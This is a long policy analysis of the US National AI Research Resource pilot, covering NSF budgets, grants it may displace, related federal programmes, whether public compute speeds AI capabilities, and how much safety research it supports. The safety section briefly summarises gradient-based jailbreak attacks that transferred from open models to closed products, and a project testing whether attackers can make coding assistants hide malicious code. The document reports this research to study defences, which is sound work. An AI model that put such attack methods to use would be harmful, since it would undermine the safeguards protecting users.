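Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NSF for 2026 and gave the agency more than twice what the president had requested. This was worth far more to AI researchers than the NAIRR money. But Congress protected every field, and COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) credits lobbying by scientists in general, so support for AI doesn't explain the increase over the request.

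The following year, the House appropriations committee approved a smaller NSF budget of $7 billion by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give the main research account 10% less than in 2026, and that account would also have to cover science education, which had its own $938 million in 2026. Compared with the two 2026 budgets combined, the cut is about 21%. COSSA reported that the committee still told NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing. Doing more AI research with a smaller budget would leave less money for other work. Six weeks later, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the CREATE AI Act without having to decide what to cut.

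### How a programme can run without its own appropriation

Congress funds NSF through six accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The largest, Research and Related Activities, pays for most grants and for much of the equipment scientists share. Congress sets the total for each account and gives some instructions about particular programmes, often in the report that accompanies the law. NSF decides how to divide the remaining money. It can therefore start a programme that isn't named in any law, as long as the work falls within the account's general purpose.

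The pilot needed little new money because NSF could reassign resources it already controlled. Its computing directorate had $136 million for research infrastructure in 2025. Supercomputer centres already had awards to run machines for scientists in every field, and NSF could give AI projects a share of the time on those machines. The directorate's staff could write the call for proposals and organise the reviews as part of their existing jobs. NSF also announced in a bulletin on its AI work that it had selected ten datasets for the pilot through a data programme.

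Other agencies had also paid for their machines and data from their own appropriations, and company donations never passed through the federal budget. A donation can also be worth much less than its stated value. Companies usually price cloud credits at the rate a customer would pay, but lending a machine that would otherwise sit idle costs them little.

This arrangement let the pilot open quickly, but officials who can move money into NAIRR without a vote in Congress can also move it out. The $30 million in 2026 gives the programme some protection for a year. The same funding agreement requires NSF to share money fairly among its basic research directorates and to let none of them fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. That rule protects fields such as chemistry from losing most of a grant programme to AI, but it also makes it harder for NSF to expand NAIRR out of its own budget.

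### How many grants would NAIRR displace?

If NSF had to run NAIRR from its existing budget, as CRA warned in April 2025, it could fund fewer research grants. NSF expected a typical research grant in 2025 to pay $192,400 a year for three years, or $577,200 in total. At that average, spending $30 million on NAIRR instead would mean roughly 52 fewer grants.

| Yearly cost of NAIRR | Grants displaced, 2025 averages | Share of 5,800 new grants | Grants displaced, 2027 request | Share of 2,100 new grants |
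|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (Operations Center only) | 12 | 0.2% | 10 | 0.5% |
| $30 million (2026 appropriation) | 52 | 0.9% | 43 | 2% |
| $433 million (task force's plan) | 751 | 13% | 619 | 29% |

The number of displaced grants is lower in the 2027 columns because NSF expected the average grant to be larger, at about $700,000. But the share is higher because NSF would make so few grants. At its present size, NAIRR displaces few projects under either budget. Paying for the full programme out of the president's requested budget would displace nearly three in ten of NSF's new research grants. CRA's concern was therefore reasonable for the resource the task force designed, but it is much less serious for the one that exists.

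NSF could take some of the money from its computing infrastructure budget, which is a more natural source than ordinary research grants. In 2025, $30 million was 22% of what the computing directorate had for infrastructure. Taking it from there would leave other scientists, some of whom also use AI, with fewer machines or support staff. But grant holders who get free computing from NAIRR don't have to spend grant money on cloud services, so researchers get back part of the cost.

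NAIRR has probably already displaced some other NSF spending, even though Congress gave it a sum of its own. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* (MacKenzie, Americans for Responsible Innovation) describes the $30 million as "new appropriations". But the Research and Related Activities account, which includes the computing directorate, received the same amount, $7,176.5 million, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the $30 million did not increase its total. Any part of the $30 million that NSF wasn't already spending on NAIRR had to come from something else in that account. Inflation also reduced what the account could buy each year.

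### The AI Institutes

The National AI Research Institutes have received far more public money than NAIRR. Each brings several universities together for about five years to work on a subject such as weather, teaching or drug discovery. By 2024 there were 27, with nearly $500 million in funding. In a table of the centres it supports, NSF counted 22 institutes in 2025, with 334 academic institutions taking part. The Department of Agriculture also funds institutes and probably funded the other five, since NSF's table includes none on farming. The lower count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any had closed.

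Unlike NAIRR, the institutes pay for people. A doctoral student can draw a salary from an institute and apply to NAIRR for computing time. The institutes mostly study uses of AI, and the University of Maryland's Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society is the only one on NSF's list with "trustworthy" in its name. Others may still study reliability or misuse. One at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for example, works on cyber threats.

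For 2027, NSF planned to direct new money for its AI Institutes to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum research. A large expansion of the institutes was unlikely, because NSF expected to spend roughly $200 million on all its research centres, and the institutes are one of several groups of centres.

NSF has also put $75 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for scientists. NVIDIA is contributing another $77 million. NSF's share is two and a half times NAIRR's 2026 appropriation, although it covers the whole project rather than a single year. A single award like this can therefore influence the direction of public AI research more than the NAIRR budget does.

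### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI systems to speed up discovery. NSF's part is to support laboratories that run experiments automatically, AI methods for planning research, and very large datasets for training AI systems.

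The department's computing partnerships are much larger than NAIRR. It has agreements with AMD for machines at Oak Ridge and with NVIDIA and Oracle for machines at Argonne. One of the Argonne systems, announced in October 2025, is to have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a newer design than the H100. The federally funded machines in the NAIRR pilot were equivalent to about 1,700 H100s in January 2026. The government is therefore willing to back public computing at a scale that only the largest companies used to reach, when the purpose is science or national security and a company shares the cost.

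Genesis is a poor substitute for NAIRR, though. Its main aim is to use AI to study physics, biology and materials, while many NAIRR applicants want to study AI itself. The Department of Energy also decides who uses its machines. A small college studying how language models fail would benefit only if the department set aside computing time for that kind of work.

### CAISI

CAISI, the NIST office that tests advanced AI models, received up to $10 million for 2026, at most a third of NAIRR's appropriation. NIST's total budget rose by $392 million to $1.85 billion, with at least $55 million for AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. At most a small part of the increase went to testing advanced models.

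ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reported that the administration requested only about $800 million for NIST in 2027. The AI Action Plan had relied on NIST for model evaluation.

The CAISI bill that the House Science Committee considered in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" for the office's duties, according to Roll Call. He withdrew his $100 million amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the office needed and that the number would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans, according to House Science Committee Republicans.

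The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he supported raising the amount and promised to work on it, but he didn't want the change to slow the bill down. The withdrawals therefore don't show that members opposed a larger budget. Waiting may have been good tactics, since the committee went on to approve the bill unanimously. But Obernolte, Babin and the committee's senior Democrat all wanted to settle the funding, and none of them put it to a vote. Even so, CAISI's supporters got further than NAIRR's, since their bill specifies twice the 2026 appropriation and the CREATE AI Act specifies no amount.

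### Is a small budget enough?

The best defence of NAIRR's budget is that the programme coordinates resources and doesn't need to own them. At $7 million a year, its Operations Center would use less than a quarter of a $30 million appropriation. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported the center's cost as $35 million a year, which was probably the total for five years.

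Other public budgets do pay for hardware. In 2027 NSF requested $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large new system for scientists in all fields. That is nearly three times NAIRR's 2026 appropriation, and it comes from the construction account, so it doesn't compete directly with research grants. Counting only money labelled "NAIRR" understates public spending on academic AI computing, and a fair estimate would include some of the facility's funding.

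Partners' contributions are harder to predict. UIDP valued industry's donations to the pilot at $80 million a year. Adding the $30 million from Congress makes $110 million, about a quarter of the yearly average in the task force's plan. NVIDIA roughly matched NSF's money for the open models project. Nine of NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, which support technology industries in particular parts of the country, attracted over $1.5 billion in matching commitments from states, companies and non-profits after NSF invested $135 million. That is about $11 for every federal dollar. At that ratio, $30 million from Congress would bring NAIRR's total to roughly $360 million, not far short of the plan.

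I think the lower estimates are more realistic. States and companies invest in the Engines because they expect jobs and products in their own region, but NAIRR's computing goes to researchers anywhere in the country, often for work with no commercial use. The AI Institutes are a closer comparison, and NSF estimated that all 22 together drew $41 million from other sources in 2025. Pledges can also lapse, as happened when three of the pilot's commercial clouds were paused.

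States and philanthropists can also buy hardware, and the regional hubs that NSF announced in August 2026 depend on them to do so. New York's government, universities and private donors have committed more than $400 million to Empire AI, a shared computing centre. That is over 13 times what Congress gave NAIRR for 2026. But Empire AI serves institutions in New York. Universities in states without such a programme still depend on what NSF can offer, and they are the ones the CREATE AI Act's sponsors most often say they want to help.

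## Does public compute speed up AI capabilities?

NAIRR is far too small to train a frontier model, but it could speed up AI less directly. Researchers who use it may find better algorithms, which companies can copy, or take jobs at those companies when they graduate. Public money also pays for open-weight models and for AI tools in the sciences. None of these routes depends mainly on the size of the machines, so even a small programme could have an effect.

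### Training large models

More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so public machines would advance capabilities directly if someone used enough of them for one training run. The pilot has never had enough compute for that. CSET calculated that the time set aside for AI projects on the first federal systems by mid-2024 totaled about 3.2×10^24 FLOP. That would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, if all of it had gone to a single run without waste. It would not have been enough for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By CSET's calculation, training GPT-4 would have taken all six systems 64 days at full speed, which implies about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP.

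The federal machines available to the pilot in January 2026 were equivalent to roughly 1,700 H100s. If each H100 runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, about a third faster than in CSET's conversion, and training jobs reach 40% of that speed, the machines could perform 2.1×10^25 FLOP in a year (1,700 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). That is enough to train one GPT-4, but only if a single AI team had the machines all year and no physicists, chemists or other AI teams used them.

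The table divides that total among 500 projects, roughly the number of teams and educators who joined between mid-2025 and September 2026.

| Computing | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allocated to pilot projects by mid-2024 | 3.2×10^24 | About a seventh | 1/160 |
| All federal machines of January 2026, for a year | 2.1×10^25 | Equal | 1/24 |
| Average share of each of 500 projects | 4.3×10^22 | 1/500 | 1/12,000 |

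Company donations could raise these figures. In *Cerebras announces support for NSF's NAIRR Pilot* (Mody, 2024), the chip company offered researchers up to 4×10^18 FLOP per second on its machines, slightly more than CSET's six federal systems combined. A full year at that speed and 40% utilization would add 5×10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to about a seventh of Grok 4's training compute. But the offer was a maximum, and the speed is the company's own figure.

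The full resource that the NAIRR Task Force designed would come closer. Clark's estimate for Meta implies a price of about $30,000 per H100. At that price, one of the resource's $750 million purchases would cover 25,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Running together for a year, the chips would complete about 3×10^26 FLOP, a little over 60% of Grok 4's total. However, tens of thousands of people would share the machines under the plan, and frontier models would keep growing.

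This reassurance doesn't apply to every public machine. Even if the 100,000 Blackwell chips planned for Argonne were only as fast as H100s, they could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months.

The funding gap is even wider. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the four companies would spend the $2.6 billion in the task force's six-year plan in about 31 hours, and NAIRR's 2026 appropriation of $30 million in 22 minutes. Much of their investment is for serving customers rather than training new models, but even 1% of it would be about 17 times the plan's yearly average. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an older comparison, in which Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as much as the federal government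 allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

### Better algorithms

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Academics usually publish their methods, so a company with a hundred thousand chips can apply an idea that a student tested on eight. The small size of NAIRR's projects therefore gives much less reason to think they won't speed up AI capabilities.

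In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop algorithmic innovations, to find out whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. About half of the innovations could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 GPUs.

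The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. FlashAttention, a faster way for a transformer to compare the words in a text, took 6.2×10^20. A NAIRR award can provide much more compute than either used. The sample request for 50,000 hours on A100s that Michael and Middelkoop rated excellent would provide about 2.2×10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization, over 500 times the figure for the transformer. By Barnett's estimates, 25 of the 36 innovations took less compute than that request would provide. Some of the 25 needed hundreds of chips at once for a short test, which a typical NAIRR project would not get.

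Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total compute behind each discovery, including earlier failures, was higher. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will use around 10^24 FLOP, almost a third of all the compute that CSET found allocated to the pilot's early projects. NAIRR is therefore becoming less adequate for this kind of work, at least in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training and the only one Barnett studied.

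Having the resources to make a discovery also doesn't guarantee making it. In Barnett's list, universities produced seven of the 36 innovations, four of them in the United States. Yet *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies. The two samples cover different work, and Barnett warned that developers tend to cite their own colleagues, so his list probably understates what universities contributed. Still, the difference between three quarters of the papers and a fifth of the adopted methods is large.

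Other studies don't settle whether academia or industry has the better ideas. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues as showing that industry papers are more disruptive and more often produce leading models. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) cites the same study as confirming that academia leads in AI innovation. Both may be partly right, because a paper can contain a new idea without changing what other people do.

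### Why large developers gain most

The benefit of an algorithm can depend on how much compute its user has. In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible. They altered one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain, which includes the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time.

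Training the old and new designs at several sizes explained more of the missing improvement. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. It rose to 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7. All the changes together gave a factor of 3,360. Because such gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 88% of the total.

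Both advances came from companies, but a university could have afforded to test the transformer, whose advantage was already growing at very small scales. A similar discovery by an academic may therefore help the largest developers far more than it helps other academics. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a decade of algorithmic progress may have yielded only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute.

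The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the researchers projected their results across five orders of magnitude of compute. It still accepts the general point, partly because people who build large models report the same thing. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. A method that is valuable at large scale can also look unimpressive in a small test. Mid-sized public machines would help academics tell these cases apart, which would make their published results more useful to companies.

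Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models that combined each year's designs with every year's datasets. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could complete in about seven hours, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

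NAIRR can support this work. Researchers can test a way of filtering web pages on small models, and anyone can use the resulting dataset. But Patel and Han expected careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from more mediocre text. Patel and Han's experiments were also too small to show most of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to scale, and Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data. It is unclear how much of either gain would carry over to a frontier model.

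### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards instead of examples of correct answers, is the best-documented case of public research feeding into today's AI. Andrew Barto developed much of it with his student Richard Sutton after coming to the University of Massachusetts Amherst as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Their first project examined a theory of memory and learning in the brain by A. H. Klopf, a scientist at an Air Force laboratory. Barto recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding of Academic Research* that only basic-research funding could have supported the project, because the theory was so far outside mainstream science.

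One result was temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions as it goes along. In the standard form, the error is r + γV(s′) − V(s). V(s) is the future reward the program predicts from its present situation, r is the reward it receives on the next step, and V(s′) is its prediction from the new situation. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The program adjusts V(s) in proportion to the error, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. According to NSF, Barto and Sutton showed in 1981 that this method explained animal behaviour the existing model of learning could not. A 1995 study connected the same calculation to dopamine neurons in the brain.

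*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, written by Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) for the Computing Research Association, recounts how NSF supported Barto through programmes in robotics, AI and cognitive science. NSF's *Reinforcement learning* traces the work through Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through problems, and Patel and Han credit it with many of the advances of the past two years. The computing society ACM gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, the field's highest prize, and Google's Jeff Dean called their tools "a central pillar of the AI boom" in the announcement.

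This is strong evidence that public research can advance capabilities, but weaker evidence about public compute. The grants gave Barto and Sutton time to work on an unpopular subject, and 35 years passed between the 1981 result and AlphaGo. Support was also unreliable. Barto told Axios, in *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), that he sometimes could not get funding because he refused to switch to a fashionable subject. The story comes largely from NSF and researchers who want more federal money, and they naturally choose a success. A fair estimate of the average grant's effect would include the many projects that led nowhere.

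### Where graduates go

Public compute also gives doctoral students skills that frontier developers want, such as running experiments across dozens of GPUs. Expanding the AI workforce is one of NSF's stated goals for NAIRR. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI doctorates taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) gives 70%, citing work by Ahmed and colleagues, though the two figures may come from the same source.

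These percentages are an upper limit on the share that frontier developers receive, because "industry" includes banks, drug companies and small software firms. They also don't measure what NAIRR adds, because most of its students would have earned their degrees anyway, and a company with its own clusters can teach new employees to use them. The programme would increase the supply of skilled researchers mainly where a university had no suitable equipment.

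Better public computing resources could also keep some people out of industry. If professors no longer needed part-time company posts to get computing power, companies would lose some of their academic help. Nobody appears to have compared the careers of NAIRR users with those of similar researchers, so the size of both effects is unknown. Salaries probably affect career choices more than GPU access does, so public computing would keep few people out of industry. At its present size, the pilot probably has little effect on companies' hiring either.

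### Publicly funded open models

NSF's award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is a better test of whether public compute speeds up AI capabilities than an ordinary NAIRR project because it concentrates money on one goal. NSF and NVIDIA are putting a combined $152 million into open models for science. If Ai2 spent all of it on H100s at $30,000 each, it could buy about 5,000 chips. Running for a year at 40% utilization, they could perform 6×10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total and an eighth of Grok 4's. The actual total will be lower because the money must also pay for staff and running costs over the life of the project.

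Ai2 could therefore train models that no university group could, but it would still be well behind the frontier. Its openness might have more influence than its compute. Ai2 publishes the parameters, data and methods for its OLMo models, so other developers can copy the whole process. Patel and Han used OLMo 2 as their example of a 2025 model design and took training settings for small models from Ai2's published instructions. Outsiders can also study a model for flaws more easily when they know how it was made.

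The leading companies probably learn little from this, because OLMo 2 largely combined techniques that were already public. Smaller companies and foreign laboratories have more to gain, since they can avoid months of trial and error. But they could already learn from Meta and DeepSeek, which had described in detail how they built Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, although they did not release all the training data. Taufer and colleagues quote Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, as saying that papers by Chinese companies had become the best way to learn about large language models. On this evidence, the Ai2 award does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones.

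That could change if Ai2 found a better method than the companies had, since it would publish the method in full. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to contribute, because developers who adopt open models need chips to run them.

Academics can also improve models that companies have released. Besiroglu and colleagues note that releasing a model lowers a company's costs for testing, debugging and improving it. After Google released BERT, academics and others studied it widely, and 65 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, about 3% of the total, examined or experimented on BERT and related models. A researcher who uses NAIRR to make Llama cheaper to run is doing development work that Meta doesn't pay for, even if the project has another purpose.

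### AI in the sciences

Many NAIRR projects apply AI to subjects such as medicine or farming. A model that predicts crop yields doesn't make a language model better at reasoning, so most of this work advances general AI very little. It does make AI more capable within its own field, where having less compute than industry limits progress less. The protein model ProtT5-XXL, for example, needed only a small fraction of the compute used for industry's largest models. A specialised biology model could also help someone cause harm, even if it lacks general abilities such as conversation.

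Scientific research can also advance AI indirectly, as Klopf's theory of the brain did. But that took decades, and nobody could have identified the useful project by reading its application. There is little systematic evidence on how often this happens.

### Would companies have found the same results anyway?

A public discovery speeds up AI only by the extra time companies would have taken to make it themselves. For some methods, this time seems to have been short. A university group published FlashAttention in May 2022, but a Google team had published another way to compute attention with less memory in December 2021. Barnett lists both among the methods behind Llama 3. FlashAttention was also much faster, so the two are not interchangeable, but Google was already working on the same bottleneck.

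DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months of o1's release. This shows how quickly a competitor can catch up once it knows something is possible. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek would have had the idea independently, and Epoch AI suggests DeepSeek may have trained partly on the outputs of other models.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that better software makes training about ten times more efficient each year, with a plausible range from two to 50. At the central rate, efficiency doubles about every three and a half months, so a publicly funded discovery that doubled it would bring a given level of capability forward by about that long, and only if no company would have found it. At the bottom of the range, the same discovery would bring that capability forward by a year. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured less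 than doubled efficiency.

A rare discovery could have a much larger effect. A 352-fold gain, like the one Gundlach's team attributed to the transformer, equals about two and a half years of progress at Epoch's central rate. Companies are least likely to duplicate research that looks unprofitable, as reinforcement learning did for much of Barto's career. Taufer and colleagues want public money for new designs to replace the transformer because companies may neglect them. If they are right, this is also the work most likely to speed up capabilities, which is a difficulty for NAIRR's supporters. The proposed designs might be easier to understand and control, but a company could adopt one for its performance alone.

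AI systems now do some of the companies' research. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the trend is real, the incremental improvements that academics often publish will lose value first. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past gains in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

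Whether automation also reduces the value of more original ideas depends partly on what limits progress. Epoch AI describes a common model in which doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI could set off accelerating progress without more hardware, and outside researchers would soon contribute a tiny share of the work. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch's author doubts that progress will accelerate this way, because researchers need large amounts of compute to test ideas at scale. If compute is the limit, companies would have more ideas than they could test, and one more university paper would add little.

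Automation could also make academic work more useful to companies. An AI system can read every new paper and run a small test of each method, which no human team has time to do, so an obscure idea that once would have gone unnoticed for decades might be used in a frontier model within months. University researchers can also use AI systems for coding and analysis, which would let them get more out of each GPU-hour that NAIRR provides.

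## Does public compute produce safety research?

The NAIRR pilot has supported some safety research, but safety was the main aim of only three projects in a sample of 20. NSF gave safety less priority after the pilot's first call for proposals. Safety researchers also lack things that a supercomputer can't supply, including money to pay staff and access to companies' models.

### What safety research needs

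Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes while running, and companies that sell access through an interface reveal neither. An open-weight model provides both, if the researchers have enough memory to load it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes. The largest machine that Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) recommends for smaller projects has four A100s, with 320 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. That is enough to load a model with 100 billion parameters, but not the largest open-weight models.

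Some interpretability methods also need a lot of compute. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into features people may recognise, such as a place name or a faulty line of code. Google DeepMind released hundreds of them for its Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, or roughly 6×10^22 FLOP, and most were for models with only 2 billion or 9 billion parameters. A NAIRR project with an equal share of the federal machines would need about a year and a half to do the same. Academics can download Google's autoencoders for free, but few could produce a similar set for a much larger model.

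Idle time is another obstacle. A researcher probing a model runs a short experiment, then studies the result and decides what to try next while the GPUs holding the model sit idle. For its larger machines, Microsoft preferred projects that could keep the GPUs fully occupied. Participants in the workshop that Gil and Jha described said that supercomputer centres focus most on large training runs, because those use the most computing. These priorities make sense for expensive machines, but they favour researchers who train models over those who inspect them.

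Evaluation, which tests what a model does, usually takes less computing because researchers can run a finished model. A small award can be enough even when some training is involved. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a simulated environment from Cornell University in which AI systems try to tie and untie ropes. The team used one of the pilot's start-up awards to train and test several systems, and found that they managed simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. Safety evaluations are limited more by shortages of specialist staff and access to frontier models than by a lack of computing. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, and only the developer can let outsiders test a closed model without its safety filters.

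Robustness researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and for defences against them. If they have the model's parameters, they can calculate which change to a prompt most increases the chance of a forbidden answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues did this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), using open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The strings of text they found also worked against closed products from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally against Anthropic's Claude. This kind of work needs open models and a moderate number of chips, so NAIRR suits it well. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, used the pilot's machines to develop MalInstructCoder, which tests whether an attacker can get AI coding assistants to hide malicious code in results that look normal.

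Oversight research studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a system that is better than they are at a task. Researchers often approximate this by having a small model supervise a slightly larger one. A group with four GPUs can run such an experiment, but it can't tell whether the method would work on a frontier model. Studies of human supervisors also require recruiting and paying participants. This research mainly lacks access to frontier models and money to pay people.

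Grants matter to all four kinds of research because a NAIRR award doesn't pay salaries. Allen and Taufer reported that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025 and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%, although its total funding held steady.

Other funders pay for safety research directly. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, asked applicants for interpretability grants to choose between money for computing and time on its own machines, according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. Counting their choices would help show whether these researchers lack chips or only the money to rent them. The British government's AI Security Institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in total funding. That is more than Congress gave NAIRR for 2026, and all of it is for research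 on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. Divided equally among the 60 projects, it would come to £450,000 each.

### How the calls for proposals changed

Safety had the highest priority at the start. In the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, in early 2024, the theme was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and reviewers judged how well each project fitted it. The call listed five research aims:

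- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to attack
- assuring that models reflect society's values and obey safety guarantees

Projects in health care, the environment and other subjects could win time only as a secondary choice.

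Even so, the theme was broad. A team could satisfy the second aim by making a model more accurate, which a company trying to sell the model would also do. Projects were meant to finish within six months, so the call suited tests of existing models better than long investigations.

The 35 projects that won computing time in the first round covered much more than safety. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024) gave seven examples of their subjects. One was the safety and security of language models, three concerned privacy or the protection of medical images, and the others were permafrost, aquatic science and farm pests. Argonne National Laboratory hosted three of the 35, on AI substitutes for large simulations, tools for climate research, and trustworthy AI for science (ALCF, *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*). NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reported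 that one of its researchers would get 50,000 GPU-hours for work on AI vision models.

FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, praising the projects' "unbelievable span" of places, ideas and applications. Breadth was one of NAIRR's purposes, but it also shows how little the theme had limited the range of projects.

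Safety lost its special position on 6 May 2024, when the pilot opened its general call. ALCF listed 13 focus areas for that call, eight for all fields and five for particular fields. One of the five covered safety, reliability, security and privacy together. This change came under President Biden, more than a year before the Trump administration revised the priorities and dropped the word "safety", so the later revision explains only part of the decline. A programme meant to serve every science was always likely to widen its call once it had more machines to offer.

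### How much of the pilot is safety research?

NSF has the records to determine whether the pilot produced safety research. Its *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed evaluating the pilot during fiscal year 2026, using interviews, documents and "project mapping data". But the evaluation would cover only one topic, chosen from trustworthy AI, human health, and the environment and infrastructure, and only one of two questions, about either lessons for the full programme or early results. It could therefore leave out safety altogether, and even a study of trustworthy AI might not show how many projects worked on safety.

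There is no official count, so the table gives a rough idea by classifying a small sample of 20 projects from three published lists. A project counts as safety research if its title or description suggests that its main aim is to understand, test or prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. It counts as partly about safety if reliability or security is a secondary aim. The lists are NSF's five examples from 2026, the eight projects in the AI Alliance and IBM's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, and seven of the finalists for Microsoft's grand challenge awards.

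| List | Projects | Mainly safety | Partly safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| AI Alliance | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft Research | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) |

The three safety projects are MalInstructCoder, the National Deep Inference Fabric (described below) and a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both text and images. One of the two partial cases would make AI agents more reliable at multi-step tasks. The other would let agents adjust chip-design software in a controlled environment, mainly to produce better chips faster. Most of the rest apply AI to subjects such as cement, carbon capture and Alzheimer's disease, or make language models cheaper to train and run.

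The true share could be very different. Even in a random sample, three projects out of 20 would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and this sample is not random. NSF chose its examples to show the pilot at its best, while IBM and Microsoft invited projects on their own themes. Without NSF's list, one of the remaining 15 projects is mainly about safety. The sample also leaves out most of the first round, when safety had priority, and ignores how much computing each project used. The pilot publishes an abstract for every award, so someone could classify all of them by the same rule in a few days.

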